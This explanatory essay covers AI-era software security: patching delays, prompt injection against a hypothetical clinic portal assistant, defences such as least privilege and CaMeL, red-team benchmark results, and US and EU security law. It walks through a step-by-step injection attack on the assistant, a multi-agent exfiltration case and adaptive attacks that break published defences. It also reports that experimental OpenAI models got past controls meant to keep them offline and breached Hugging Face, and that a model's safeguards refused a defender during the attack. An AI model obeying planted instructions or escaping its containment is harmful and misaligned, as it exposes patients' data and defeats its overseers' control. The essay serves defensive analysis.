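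Google's figures fit the early, dangerous part of the curve. Defenders disclosed more flaws each month, and attackers still found more zero-days than the year before. The figures don't prove the theory, since nobody has measured how much either side invested, and zero-days could have risen for other reasons. If the theory is right, zero-days should eventually become rarer while defenders search as hard as ever, because attackers would keep finding flaws that somebody had already fixed. The August figure suggests the opposite. Mozilla's results suggest that a few products may be further along the curve than most, but we need several more months of data to tell.

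Even finding every flaw wouldn't stop N-day attacks, because they exploit flaws that defenders already know about. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University whom Lake interviewed, thinks the attackers' advantage may be temporary, because AI could one day install urgent patches on a running website without interrupting it. That would shorten the delay at step 6, where defenders are slowest.

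Restricting access to the strongest models might allow more time for this, but the Academies doubt that such limits would last, since the technology spreads quickly. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When an AI agent attacked the company Hugging Face in July, the first model the company asked for help refused because of its safeguards against hacking. Forlini reports that Hugging Face then used a freely downloadable Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to help fend off the attack.

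### Who gets the patch in time

People who use a modern browser or a cloud service are in the best position. The browser downloads its own updates, so users only have to restart it. Cloud customers don't even have to restart anything, because the supplier fixes its own servers.

Hospitals have a much harder time. In March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. About two months later, a self-spreading program called WannaCry used that flaw to lock computers around the world and demand payment. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that the March patch covered.

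Organisations sometimes patch slowly out of caution. A hospital has to make sure that an update won't disable a scanner or a drug pump, and it may need the manufacturer's approval before changing anything. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. An automatic system that installed every patch within an hour would close the n-day window, but it could also spread a faulty update just as quickly.

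Old devices may never get a patch, because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or no longer exists. If AI finds a flaw in one, the owner can only replace it, disconnect it or put other protections around it. Routers are a common example, since many people install one and forget about it. Greig reports that 14 per cent of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited between January and August were in security products and other equipment at the edge of a network.

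When volunteers maintain software, both fixing flaws and getting the fixes to users can be difficult. A few people working in their spare time may suddenly receive hundreds of reports from AI systems, each needing a careful fix. Their fixes then have to reach users through every product that contains their code. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of programs used to keep records of their activity. Its volunteers released a patch quickly but needed several more to fix the flaw fully. Many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j, and a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

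The clinic could avoid much of this by moving its portal to a supplier that runs portals for hundreds of clinics. It would then get each fix as soon as the supplier installed it, without needing its own technician. But a single break-in at the supplier could expose patient data from every clinic it serves. In 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims across the United States, and took data on about 190 million people. For a clinic with one part-time contractor, the hosted portal is probably still safer, provided the supplier protects its staff accounts better than Change Healthcare did.

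## Are AI systems harder to secure than other software?

A hosted portal would get the clinic its patches sooner, but no patch so far removes the main weakness of the portal's AI assistant, which is that it can treat part of a patient's message as an instruction from the clinic. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.

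### One stream of text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. When the clinic's assistant drafts a reply, the clinic's instructions, the patient's message and the patient's record all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the clinic's instructions priority, but the model learns this only as a tendency. The model has nothing like the separation between instructions and data that a parameterised query gives a database.

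Instructions and data are also hard to separate in ordinary use. A patient who writes "please answer in Polish" is giving an instruction, and the clinic wants the assistant to follow it. An assistant that ignored every request in the messages it read would be useless, so the assistant has to judge which requests are legitimate, and attackers can exploit that judgement.

Suppose an attacker has an account on the portal and wants to see a neighbour's test results. An attack could go like this:

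1. The attacker sends a message containing a passage that looks like a note from the clinic's own software and asks for the neighbour's results.
2. The assistant reads the passage along with its real instructions and treats it as one of them.
3. The assistant requests the neighbour's file. The records system trusts the assistant, so it hands the file over.
4. The assistant writes the results into its draft. If the clinician is in a hurry and doesn't notice, they go to the attacker.

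Nobody has stolen a password or corrupted any memory, and the records system has worked as its designers intended.

The security company Reco got a similar result with a sales assistant in Salesforce's Agentforce software. Its testers planted a fake internal note in a customer record. The assistant, which ran on one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, then searched for a different company's deals, even though it had instructions never to follow commands it found in records.

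### Why it may never go away

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that defenders may never fully mitigate prompt injection. Programmers could fix SQL injection completely because a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model doesn't make that distinction, since it only predicts the next token. Filters, special training and markings around untrusted text are all attempts to add it.

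David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix most such programs by making them check who is making the request. David C thinks a language model will always be confusable to some degree, and that an organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may have to do without one.

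This argument rests on how current models work, so it isn't a theorem like Cohen's. Someone might still design a model that keeps instructions and data apart. We also can't infer from the argument how often attacks will succeed, which could be one time in two or one in a million.

Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about Atlas, its web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), it wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This admission deserves some weight because OpenAI has an interest in selling such agents. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

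OpenAI found that attack using an AI attacker it had trained to break its own agent. The attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't, so OpenAI hopes to discover new kinds of attack first and train the agent to resist them. Mozilla makes much the same argument about Firefox, but its engineers remove each flaw they find, whereas training only makes an attack less likely to work, and a reworded version may still succeed. David C doubts that defenders can eliminate this kind of attack. OpenAI aims to solve the problem in the economic sense, by making attacks too difficult and costly to be worthwhile.

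### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Researchers had already been through a long contest like this over image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a model mislabel a picture. Many groups published defences against these "adversarial examples", but other researchers kept breaking the defences. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detection methods in 2017. The following year, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences from a leading conference and broke six completely and a seventh in part. Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more in 2020, even though their inventors had tried to test them against attackers who adapt to the defence.

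In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Once attackers studied each defence and adjusted to it, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

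A model trained to resist prompt injection failed against 2 per cent of the attacks in a standard test set, but against 96 per cent of adapted attacks. The attackers beat another defence 76 per cent of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time once they knew. On a selected set of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the more than 500 participants in an online contest collectively succeeded in every case.

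Testing a defence against a fixed set of known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will cope with an attacker who has read about it. This matters for any law that relies on such tests. Nasr and colleagues add that no experiment can prove a defence robust; researchers can only try hard to break it and fail. Herley makes the same point about security claims in general.

The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be, so the attackers had a lot of computing power and, in some tests, feedback that real attackers wouldn't have. The results are strong evidence against claims to have stopped prompt injection, but weaker evidence about whether a defence is worth having. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attacks.

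Training agents on more known attacks may not help much either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more prompt injection attacks had made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated many times.

### How current models perform

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. To count as a success, an attack usually had to do harm and stay hidden from the user. Every model was hijacked, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack.

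Even a success rate of half a per cent would give an attacker who can keep trying about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a clinic might notice 200 strange messages. But the number of successful attacks in the contest rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. They could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the contest's success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

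Later models resist the attacks collected from such contests much better. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document about the model's safety tests, an attacker with 15 tries at a fixed set of these attacks succeeded 1 per cent of the time, compared with between 24 and 53 per cent for most rival models. The table summarises tougher tests of Fable 5.1 from the same document. A scenario counts as broken if at least one try succeeded.

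| Agent's task | Attacks used | Tries per scenario | Broken without extra safeguards | Broken with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | Developed against an older model | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Using a computer by screen and mouse | From an attacker trained on these scenarios | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Writing software | From an attacker trained on these scenarios | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
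| Writing software | From a stronger version of that attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The results in the last row depend on a classifier that comes with Fable 5.1. It detects requests related to hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker went through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable 5.1 itself answered. This could mean that Fable 5.1 is very hard to hijack, but the classifier may also have diverted the most dangerous attacks, and an attacker trained on Fable 5.1's own answers might do better. Customers use the model and classifier together, so for them a safeguard against one kind of misuse made another kind of attack easier. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

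These results also show that a model can resist every attack in one setting and still be vulnerable in another. The Decoder reported that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. When the stronger attacker tried Opus 5 on 40 software tasks, it succeeded at least once on every task. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different.

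The setting most vulnerable to attack can also differ between models. In February, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding setting, but with 200 tries they succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface, even with safeguards. Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable when coding and fairly safe when using a graphical interface.

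PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests newer models on office tasks, with five tries at each. Attacks succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 per cent against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 per cent against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 per cent against Grok 4.5. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is within the margin of error, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits if customers are worried. A clinic can reduce its risk a great deal by choosing its model carefully, but none of the models tested resisted every attack.

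### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Models will sometimes be fooled, but engineers can limit the harm this causes. The oldest method is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. David C recommends a simple version that came out of an online discussion: a model should have no more access than the person whose text it is processing.

For the clinic, this means the assistant can open only the sender's own record while drafting a reply, which is the same limit that engineers could prove about the clinic's records software. The attacker's hidden request for the neighbour's results would then fail, however persuasively it was worded.

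The rule is harder to apply when a task mixes text from many people. Suppose the clinic wants a list of the day's most urgent messages. If a model read all the messages at once, one patient's message could affect how it ranked or described the others. The clinic could instead have the model read each message separately and return only an urgency score from 1 to 5, and ordinary software would then sort the messages by score. A dishonest patient could still exaggerate their own urgency, but couldn't pull anyone else's information into the list.

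OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service employee. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and some will succeed, so the company limits how much any employee can pay out. OpenAI says the most effective attacks on agents now resemble this kind of deception more than crude commands. One attack from 2025, written like a routine office email, worked half the time in testing. A filter for such messages has to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

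OpenAI therefore looks for places where untrusted text could lead to a dangerous action, such as sending data to an outsider. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for permission. Blocking is more dependable, because people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

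### How CaMeL separates reading from acting

A design called CaMeL takes this further. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025, building on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an assistant between two models. One model plans and sees only trusted instructions. The other is in quarantine, where it reads untrusted text but has no tools. In the clinic, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

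1. The clinic tells the planning model to draft a reply to a new message. Without seeing the message, the planning model writes a short program: fetch the message, fetch the record of the account that sent it, get a draft from the quarantined model, and put the draft in the clinician's queue.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the program.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and the record and returns a draft. It can't open other files or send anything.
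4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks this before every action.

The attacker's hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open the neighbour's file. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain that untrusted data can influence which planned branches the program takes but can't add a new step. They call this guarantee control-flow integrity, after the defence against memory corruption.

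That older defence had trouble with data-only attacks, and CaMeL faces a similar problem. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can still change a value that the program uses. If the plan is to send a summary to an address that appears in a document, an attacker may be able to substitute another address. CaMeL records who may read each piece of data in order to prevent this. If the clinic has written a rule against it, the interpreter would refuse to send a patient's results to an address whose owner has no right to them.

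Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With its guarantee in force, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, about a twelfth fewer than the 84 per cent completed by an unprotected assistant. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. Those attacks are a fixed set, so by the standard of Nasr and colleagues this result alone would prove little. But CaMeL doesn't rely on a model to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack shouldn't help. An adaptive attacker would have to find a mistake in the interpreter or the rules, or something the guarantee doesn't cover.

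PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions a similar system, Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks how information moves through an agent and uses fixed rules to block forbidden flows.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are true. Suppose a letter in a patient's record, forwarded from outside the clinic, contains a hidden instruction to describe an abnormal result as normal. The plan would run as written and no data would reach the wrong person, but the patient would get a dangerously misleading draft. The clinician is still the main protection against this kind of error.

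Somebody also has to write the rules about who may receive what, which is the specification problem again. If the rules for carers, insurers and specialists at other hospitals are too strict, the interpreter will keep prompting staff to approve exceptions.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, one that searched a database, and one that sent messages. When they asked the system to send a coworker a summary of some job applicants, an instruction planted in the database made it email the summary to an outsider as well.

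Each agent had followed its own rules. The first two treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which trusted everything in that request. A careless programmer makes the same mistake by pasting a surname into a database command. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a repair similar to the one for databases, giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data.

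In broader tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had it separately, and never with the added channel. Protecting each agent separately therefore removed most of the risk, at least against these attacks. The added channel made the system somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The clinic's supplier could adopt the fix for its own agents, but if the assistant works with agents from other companies, as Epic's now can, every company involved would have to keep instructions and data separate.

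CaMeL suits tasks that can be planned before reading the untrusted text, such as drafting a reply. It doesn't suit a request like "Read my email and deal with whatever comes up", because the emails determine what needs doing. The planner can prepare for some possibilities, but an agent that can respond to any request has to let the text influence its actions, which allows an attacker's text to influence them too.

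### Records inside the model

A model can also leak data it was trained on, without any hidden instruction. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce passages of its training text, including real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later, many of the same researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200. If a supplier trained a model on the clinic's messages, anyone who used that model might be able to extract some of them, and the records system couldn't stop them, because the information would be inside the model. Removing duplicates from the training text reduces the risk, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text. A method called differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, but usually makes the model less accurate. The simplest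 protection is to keep patients' records out of training and let the assistant look up each one when it needs it, so that ordinary access rules still apply.

### The model or the system around it

Language models are harder to secure than most software in one respect, because prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model itself. When programmers find an SQL injection flaw, they can replace the faulty query and be confident that the attack will no longer work. Developers can't isolate a faulty line in a language model this way. They can retrain the model, but they must then estimate from experiments how much safer it has become, and Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading such experiments can be.

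Gullible people are hard to fix too, and clinics have always employed some. But attackers can practise in private on an exact copy of a widely used model, which they can't do with a receptionist, and then use the finished attack on every clinic whose assistant runs on that model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, all through the same flaw.

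The harm this does depends on the surrounding system. The neighbour's results are at risk only because somebody let the assistant access every record while it was reading a stranger's message. Most organisations can restrict that access even though they can't change the model. With narrow access and a clinician checking each draft, the clinic's assistant may be no more dangerous to confidentiality than the rest of the portal, although a manipulated model could still write bad medical advice.

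The problem is much harder to solve for agents that are useful because they have broad access, read anything and act without supervision. Restricting such an agent's access makes it less useful. If the clinic later lets its assistant rebook appointments, write to pharmacies and answer patients without a clinician's approval, it will save more staff time, but anyone who deceives the model will also be able to use each of these new powers.

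## What security does the law now require of AI systems that hold sensitive data?

The main American and European data security laws don't forbid the clinic to give its assistant those extra powers. They mostly require protection in proportion to the risk, so a clinic can suffer a break-in without having violated the law. But lawmakers wrote many of these rules with databases and laptops in mind, so regulators and courts now have to work out how they apply to a program that a patient's message can mislead.

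### Three kinds of rule

A lawmaker who wants the clinic to protect its records can write the duty in at least three ways:

1. Named measures: the clinic must do specific things, such as encrypting every laptop.
2. A process: the clinic must assess its risks, choose measures to match them and record its reasons.
3. A result: the clinic must achieve an outcome, such as keeping outsiders away from the records, by whatever means it likes.

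Named measures are the easiest to check, because an inspector can look at each laptop, but they go out of date as attacks change. HIPAA, the main US health records law, has such a list for removing identifying details from data. A required process can keep up with new attacks, though a clinic might fill in the forms every year without changing anything. Patients care most about the result. But if Herley is right that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, an inspector can enforce a required result only after something has gone wrong. Lawmakers therefore tend to qualify the results they require with words like "reasonable" and "appropriate", and to combine the three kinds of requirement in one law.

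### Reasonable security and the FTC

The United States has no general federal law on data security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against some companies with weak security under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives its customers if it promises strong security and doesn't provide it. Even without a promise, weak security is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

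Lawyers call this standard reasonable security, meaning protection proportionate to the risk. It is a result rule, but it takes costs and benefits into account. Suppose a tool that limits which records the assistant can open costs the clinic $4,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious leak from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If a leak would do $500,000 of harm, the tool prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year (0.02 × $500,000), and the clinic would struggle to justify not buying it. If the tool cost $40,000 a year, the clinic would have a good argument for going without it. The $500,000 includes patients' losses, which a clinic counting only its own losses would leave out. Real cases are much harder to calculate because nobody knows the chance of an attack.

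The hotel company Wyndham challenged this standard as too vague. According to the FTC, hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC accused Wyndham of storing card numbers in readable text and allowing easily guessed passwords, among other failings. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies which measures the law required.

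In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against Wyndham, holding that the company needed only fair warning that its conduct could fall within the statute. The court pointed to a 2007 FTC guide to good practice. After the second break-in, Wyndham also had reason to expect that a court might find its security inadequate. The ruling only allowed the case to go ahead, and the two sides settled a few months later, so no court decided whether Wyndham's security had been unreasonable.

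The FTC did lose a later case over vagueness, against LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. A file with details of about 9,300 patients had become available on a file-sharing network, and the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme. Another appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because it didn't specify what the company had to do or stop doing. Congress can apparently impose a general duty to be reasonable, but an order that carries penalties has to be more specific.

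### The HIPAA Security Rule

The clinic also has to follow HIPAA's Security Rule, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in 2003. The rule covers clinics, hospitals and insurers, as well as companies that handle patient records for them, such as the supplier of the AI assistant. It requires them to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the electronic health information they hold, but it lets each organisation choose measures that are reasonable and appropriate for its size and technical abilities, the cost, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks.

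In practice, the rule mainly requires a process. The clinic must make an accurate and thorough analysis of its risks, reduce them to a reasonable level and keep written records. The rule also names some measures, a few of which are compulsory, such as giving each user a unique identity. Others, including encryption, are "addressable", which means the clinic may use an alternative, or in some cases do without, if it documents a good reason.

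A 2021 appeals court decision showed that the rule falls well short of requiring perfect security. M.D. Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, had lost two memory sticks and had a laptop stolen. The devices held unencrypted data on about 35,000 people, and HHS imposed a $4.3 million penalty. The court cancelled it, partly because the rule required a mechanism for encryption and the hospital had one. The rule didn't specify how effective or how resistant to human error the mechanism had to be.

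The Security Rule doesn't mention AI, but the clinic's risk analysis has to cover the assistant like any other software that handles records. The clinic should ask which records the assistant can open and who can supply text that it reads. If the clinic never considered the second question, an inspector could fault the analysis before any attack, which is an advantage of regulating process rather than results.

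HHS proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. It would make nearly all the measures compulsory, including encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) called the requirements prescriptive and strict, and another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), described widespread backlash. HHS had planned to finish the revision in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS now projects July 2027 and has moved the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that these dates are planning estimates. The existing rule stays in force for now.

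One of the proposed measures would give organisations at most 15 days to install an available patch for a critical flaw. That may already be too slow, because the attackers who hit PaperCut's customers in August 2026 needed only four days.

### The GDPR and the "state of the art"

If the clinic were in the European Union, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply. It requires measures that provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk". Organisations must weigh the state of the art, the cost, the kind of data and how they use it, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Article 32 lists encryption, the ability to restore lost data and regular testing, but only where appropriate. It therefore combines a required result, qualified by the level of risk, with a required process, and the measures it names serve more as examples than as fixed requirements.

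The GDPR doesn't define "state of the art". Security specialists usually take it to mean the best measures that are on the market and proven in practice. That is more than most organisations do but less than the latest research would allow. Limiting the assistant to the sender's own record surely qualifies, since engineers have applied least privilege for decades. It is less clear whether CaMeL does, because it was published only in 2025. If suppliers build it into ordinary products, regulators could start to expect it without a change in the law.

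This flexibility suits a field in which attackers adapt, but it could let a clinic buy the best filter on the market, believe that it had met the standard, and still have an assistant that a persistent attacker could fool. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had performed very well in their developers' own tests. A regulator would do better to ask how the whole system limits the damage from a successful attack.

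In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had taken data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a break-in doesn't by itself show that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate, but that the organisation must prove they were appropriate. Under section 5, by contrast, the FTC has to prove that a company's security was unfair. A European clinic therefore has more reason than an American one to keep good records of why it gave the assistant its access.

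### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals directly with AI security, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. They must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This requirement is also qualified, since the level need only be "appropriate". The article lists kinds of attack that developers should address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, although a hidden instruction that changes an assistant's output seems to fit the general wording.

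An assistant that only drafts replies may well fall outside the high-risk class. It would probably be high-risk if the clinic used it to rank emergency patients by urgency, or if it counted as a medical device that needs approval from an independent body. Either way, the clinic's supplier has time to prepare. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

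Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. While the law was under debate, security experts warned that a government store of unpatched flaws would tempt attackers.

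From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to provide free security updates for the product's support period, normally at least five years. Where suitable, products must install these updates automatically unless the user opts out. These rules help with the n-day problem because suppliers must write patches, and many of those patches will install without any effort by the customer. They would not help every clinic, because medical devices have their own rules and a portal that runs purely as a website may fall outside the Act.

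From 2027, manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, a duty that comes close to requiring a specific result. This is difficult but possible for ordinary software, because manufacturers can fix the flaws they know about before release. If David C is right that language models will always be confusable to some degree, a strict reading could keep every AI assistant off the market. A manufacturer would answer that the duty depends on a risk assessment, and that a hidden instruction isn't practically exploitable if the assistant can't open anything worth stealing. That reading seems more sensible, but no court has yet ruled on it.

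### What the technical standards ask about prompt injection

A clinic can't tell from a word like "appropriate" exactly which measures the law requires, so regulators and courts often look to technical standards for detail. In the United States, the most relevant is a draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published in December 2025. It adds advice about AI to the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. The advice falls under three headings: "Secure" for protecting AI systems, "Defend" for using AI in defence, and "Thwart" for resisting attacks that use AI.

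Megas and colleagues wrote the profile as voluntary guidance for managing risk, so it mostly describes a process. It could still gain legal force indirectly. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it to judge whether an organisation took enough care.

The profile is unfinished. NIST had planned a full public draft for 2026, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*, and NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses in place of AI. The vocabulary is also still under discussion. In November NIST published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST (2026) says the new draft focuses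 on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

ETSI, a European standards body, sets out 13 principles for AI security, from design to disposal, in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It includes both specific measures, such as keeping logs, and processes, such as threat modelling. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave its national members until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The British government plans to align its own code of practice for AI security with it, according to Wired-Gov.

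The ETSI standard mentions prompt injection only in its introduction, as one of the ways AI differs from other software. The NIST draft recommends that security teams follow new research on prompt injection and that staff training and simulated attacks cover it. Neither passage would stop an attack by itself, but broader provisions in both documents would help. The table applies those provisions to the attacker who asks the clinic's assistant for a neighbour's test results.

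| What the attack needs | Megas and colleagues | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the hidden request | Monitor inputs for hostile material | Check and clean data and inputs |
| The assistant can open the neighbour's record | Give an agent only the permissions its role needs | Grant only the permissions the system needs to function, and assess their risks |
| Nobody notices the results in the draft | Filter outputs and watch for unusual behaviour | Log the system's actions, and build tools that make human oversight effective |

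The middle row offers the best protection because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Megas and colleagues give access permissions top priority for securing AI systems, and they warn that AI can always leak sensitive data it has access to. They also point out that the usual way to recover from an incident, restoring an earlier version, may not work if older models have the same weakness.

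The ETSI standard says developers and operators must ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but other provisions qualify this requirement. Operators may take cost into account when they choose protections, and ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls they apply. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass the warning on to users. The clinic's supplier would therefore have to tell the clinic that it hasn't solved prompt injection.

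The standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks. This leaves room for judgement, but two testers could reach different conclusions about the same assistant. The standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them. It also does not specify that they should adapt their attacks to the defence, so an assistant could pass its tests and still be easy to fool.

### California's case against OpenAI

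On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Companies often argue after an incident that nobody could have predicted it, and a court in San Francisco may soon have to decide how well this argument works for AI.

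OpenAI and Hugging Face have already acknowledged some of the facts. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in August that experimental models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

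The court has yet to rule on Bonta's other claims. The complaint accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

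The claims are based on two general laws, neither specific to AI. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, much as section 5 does nationally. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company deceived, which could make the total far larger. The court orders might still matter more to OpenAI than the money.

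OpenAI's point about other labs may not help it much. If every lab knew of the danger, it was easier to foresee. American courts have also long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios.

Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications, including research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. If a company's warnings can be used against it in court, its lawyers may advise it to publish fewer of them. But the complaint also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little, so publishing less would carry legal risk too.

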